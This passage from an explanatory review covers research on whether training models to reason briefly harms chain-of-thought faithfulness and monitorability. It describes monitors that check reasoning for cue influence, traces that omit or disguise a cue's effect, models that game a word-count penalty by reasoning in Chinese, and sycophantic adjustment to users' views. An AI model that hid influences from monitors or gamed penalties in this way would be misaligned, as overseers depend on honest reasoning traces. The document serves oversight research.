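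*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports one of the few experiments with prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether 100 short texts were positive or negative. Asking it to explain why each step was necessary barely changed how often the steps were necessary, from 14.1% to 15.4%. Asking it to go through the emotional cues one by one raised the figure from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. The paper concludes that prompting can't create faithfulness, which is a strong conclusion to draw from 100 texts and a task the model could probably do without any steps. Neither prompt asked for compact notation.

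Without direct tests, there are reasonable arguments both for and against compact steps. They may leave out the reason a reader most needs, such as the professor's opinion or a patient's allergy. But they may also remove sentences that never affected the answer. On ARC Easy, a four-sentence explanation from Lanham and colleagues' model would mostly have had little effect on the answer, but might have led a reader to trust it more. A shorter explanation would leave out little that mattered and might be less misleading.

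The best available evidence comes from models trained to reason briefly. It doesn't apply directly to prompting because prompting, unlike training, doesn't change the model itself. The trained models also still write ordinary sentences, though fewer of them.

### Three ways to reward brevity

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on competition mathematics with three different rewards. In these formulas, "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

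```
ThinkPrune:           reward = correct, after cutting the response at L tokens
L1:                   reward = correct − α × |target length − actual length|
Group length penalty: reward = correct + β × ℓ
```

ThinkPrune's reward takes length into account only when a response exceeds the token limit. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, correct responses of 500 and 1,900 tokens receive the same reward, while a response that would have reached its answer at token 2,100 receives none.

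L1 trains a model with a target length in the prompt and penalises it for missing the target in either direction. If the target is 1,000 tokens, a response of 800 is penalised as much as one of 1,200. After training, the user can choose the target. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

The group length penalty compares several responses to the same problem:

```
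λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)
ℓ = λ for a correct response
ℓ = the smaller of 0 and λ for a wrong one
```

If three correct responses have 200, 400 and 600 tokens, their values of ℓ are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong response of 200 tokens would get 0, so a short wrong response gets no bonus. A correct response can always get a higher reward by being shorter than the others, so the pressure to shorten continues even when all the responses are already short.

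### Predicting a model's answers from its steps

To measure faithfulness, Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a method from Mayne and colleagues called normalized simulatability gain. A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the first model's answer to it. It then predicts how the first model will answer a similar question, once without seeing the written steps and once with them. If the steps show what the answer depends on, they should make the prediction easier:

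```
Gain = (accuracy with steps − accuracy without steps) / (1 − accuracy without steps)
```

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the steps and 79% of the time with them, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, which means the predictor makes 30% fewer errors with the steps.

The questions came from seven datasets, most of which involve predicting something about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes. The similar question might describe a patient who differs only in genetic risk. These are the gains, averaged over three predictors:

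| Model | Before training | ThinkPrune | Group penalty | L1, 512 tokens | L1, 1,000 tokens | L1, 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 29.6% | 33.1% | 30.6% | 26.4% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.7% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.3% | 26.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | 38.4% | 38.5% | 29.7% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. But Qwen3-8B's score rose under the group penalty, even though its steps shrank by 65%, to about 350 tokens. Olmo3-7B with a 3,000-token target wrote almost three times as much as Qwen3-8B, but its score fell by 18 points. So shorter steps alone can't explain the loss of faithfulness.

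Most of the loss in faithfulness came from the models becoming less consistent. If a model gives answer A to a question 60% of the time and answer B the rest, no predictor can be right more than 60% of the time, however good the explanation. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated this ceiling by sampling ten answers to each question. The lower ceiling accounted for more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell. Changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

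Olmo3-7B's answers about diabetes are the clearest example. Before training, it predicted diabetes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and for only 1% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its steps. After training with the 1,000-token target, it still treated glucose as the main risk factor in its steps, but it predicted diabetes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its score on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

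Lewis-Lim and colleagues reasonably distinguish this from removing information from the steps, but the result is much the same for a reader. The steps give glucose as the reason, but the answer no longer reliably follows from it.

The steps also became less informative when a small change to the question changed the model's answer, which is when a reader most needs to know which detail mattered. In these cases, seeing the original steps made the predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate even before training. After training, their accuracy fell another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

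### Detecting an unwanted influence

For monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a cue to the question and had another model read only the reasoning, to judge whether the cue had influenced the answer. They scored this monitor as follows:

```
Score = min(1, F / R) × √(C₀ × C₁)
```

F is the share of cued answers that the monitor flags, and R is a lower bound on the share of cued answers that the cue caused. C₀ is the share of responses that the monitor correctly does not flag when there is no cue. C₁ is the same share when there is a cue but the model doesn't give the cued answer.

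Suppose a model gives a certain answer 20% of the time without the cue and 80% of the time with it. Then the cue caused at least 60 of every 80 such answers given with the cue, so R is 0.75. If the monitor flags 60% of all such answers given with the cue, F is 0.6 and F / R is 0.8. If C₀ and C₁ are both 0.9, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

One set of tests used a cue that revealed the user's opinions, to check whether the model would adjust its advice to please the user. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even when its steps were up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still began by summarising the user's views and relating the answer to them, which can reveal this kind of influence in a single sentence.

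Cues in medical questions, such as a statement that most colleagues believed a particular wrong answer, were easier to lose. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three lost more than 0.2 with L1's 512-token target. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The cue's influence became harder to see in two ways. With the 512-token target, Qwen3-8B's steps often stopped mentioning the cue. The monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as support for a conclusion it had reached on medical grounds. The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A reader could easily miss the cue's influence in these cases because the steps still mention the colleagues' opinion.

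The size of the loss depended more on how much the steps were shortened than on their final length. If the same were true of prompting, drafts would be a concern, since GPT-4o's drafts on GSM8K were 79% shorter than its full sentences. But that is a guess, because in training, reward determines what the model learns to drop, whereas in Chain of Draft, the model imitates exemplars written by a person, who could choose to include what influenced the answer as well as the results.

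Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that earlier work on length penalties had mixed results. Kaufmann and colleagues found that such a penalty reduced monitorability in simple artificial tasks. MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count, but some of their models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. This may have worked because Chinese text has no spaces between words, so a program that uses spaces to count words would count very few.

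Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested three small models and didn't test agents that carry out long tasks. Their results are most relevant to single questions with one known influence.

### Safety, invented facts and other languages

A model can also change in ways that its steps don't reveal. Zeng and colleagues compared shortened models with their original versions on harmful requests, on questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer, and on exam questions in 29 languages. Here are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

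| Version | Safe responses | Admits there is no answer | Accuracy in 29 languages | Tokens on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 75.8% | 65.9% | 682 |
| L1 (exact target) | 58.8% | 79.0% | 68.2% | 553 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% | 500 |
| Preference training | 65.0% | 75.0% | 65.6% | 648 |
| "Be concise" prompt | 63.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 880 |

L1 made the model less safe but slightly better on the other two measures. Its 10-point safety loss, measured on 400 harmful requests, is about three times its standard error, but the losses of 3 to 4 points in the same column could be due to chance. TokenSkip, which removes individual tokens, mainly hurt performance across languages. On a smaller model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, L1 barely affected safety, but the share of unanswerable questions the model recognised fell from 51.0% to 34.6%.

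The last row shows the only prompted method. It is poor evidence about brevity because, on harmful requests, the instruction to be concise lengthened responses from 682 tokens to 880.

A model can be trained to give shorter responses without becoming less safe. Zeng and colleagues trained three models on pairs of responses in which the better one was also the shorter. For one of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, the share of safe responses rose from 71.5% to 82.2%, while the number of tokens it used on harmful requests fell from 1,378 to 376. The gain in safety may partly explain the drop in length, because a refusal is usually shorter than the instructions it replaces.

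Zeng and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the losses but didn't test either. Training for brevity may overwrite what the model learned in safety training, or long reasoning may give the model more opportunity to detect that a request is harmful. Only the second reason would clearly apply to prompted drafts.

### What running the code settles

When a model writes its steps as a program, running the program guarantees that the answer came from those steps, unless the program only prints an answer the model had already chosen. Some programs in Amonkar and colleagues' tests did this.

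But running a program doesn't show why the model wrote it. Suppose someone adds "A professor thinks the answer is 18" to the tank problem, and the model writes the faulty program that adds three-quarters of a tank and prints 18. The steps are readable and produce the answer, but none of them mentions the professor. The hint may have led the model to misread "until it is three-quarters full", or the model might have made that mistake anyway. To find out, we would have to remove the hint and see whether the program changes, the same test researchers use on steps written in prose.

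The guarantee also covers only questions that a program can answer. Young notes that it doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, which has no workable translation into symbols. A program can calculate a patient's dose, for example, but it can't show that the model gave the right weight to the patient's wishes.
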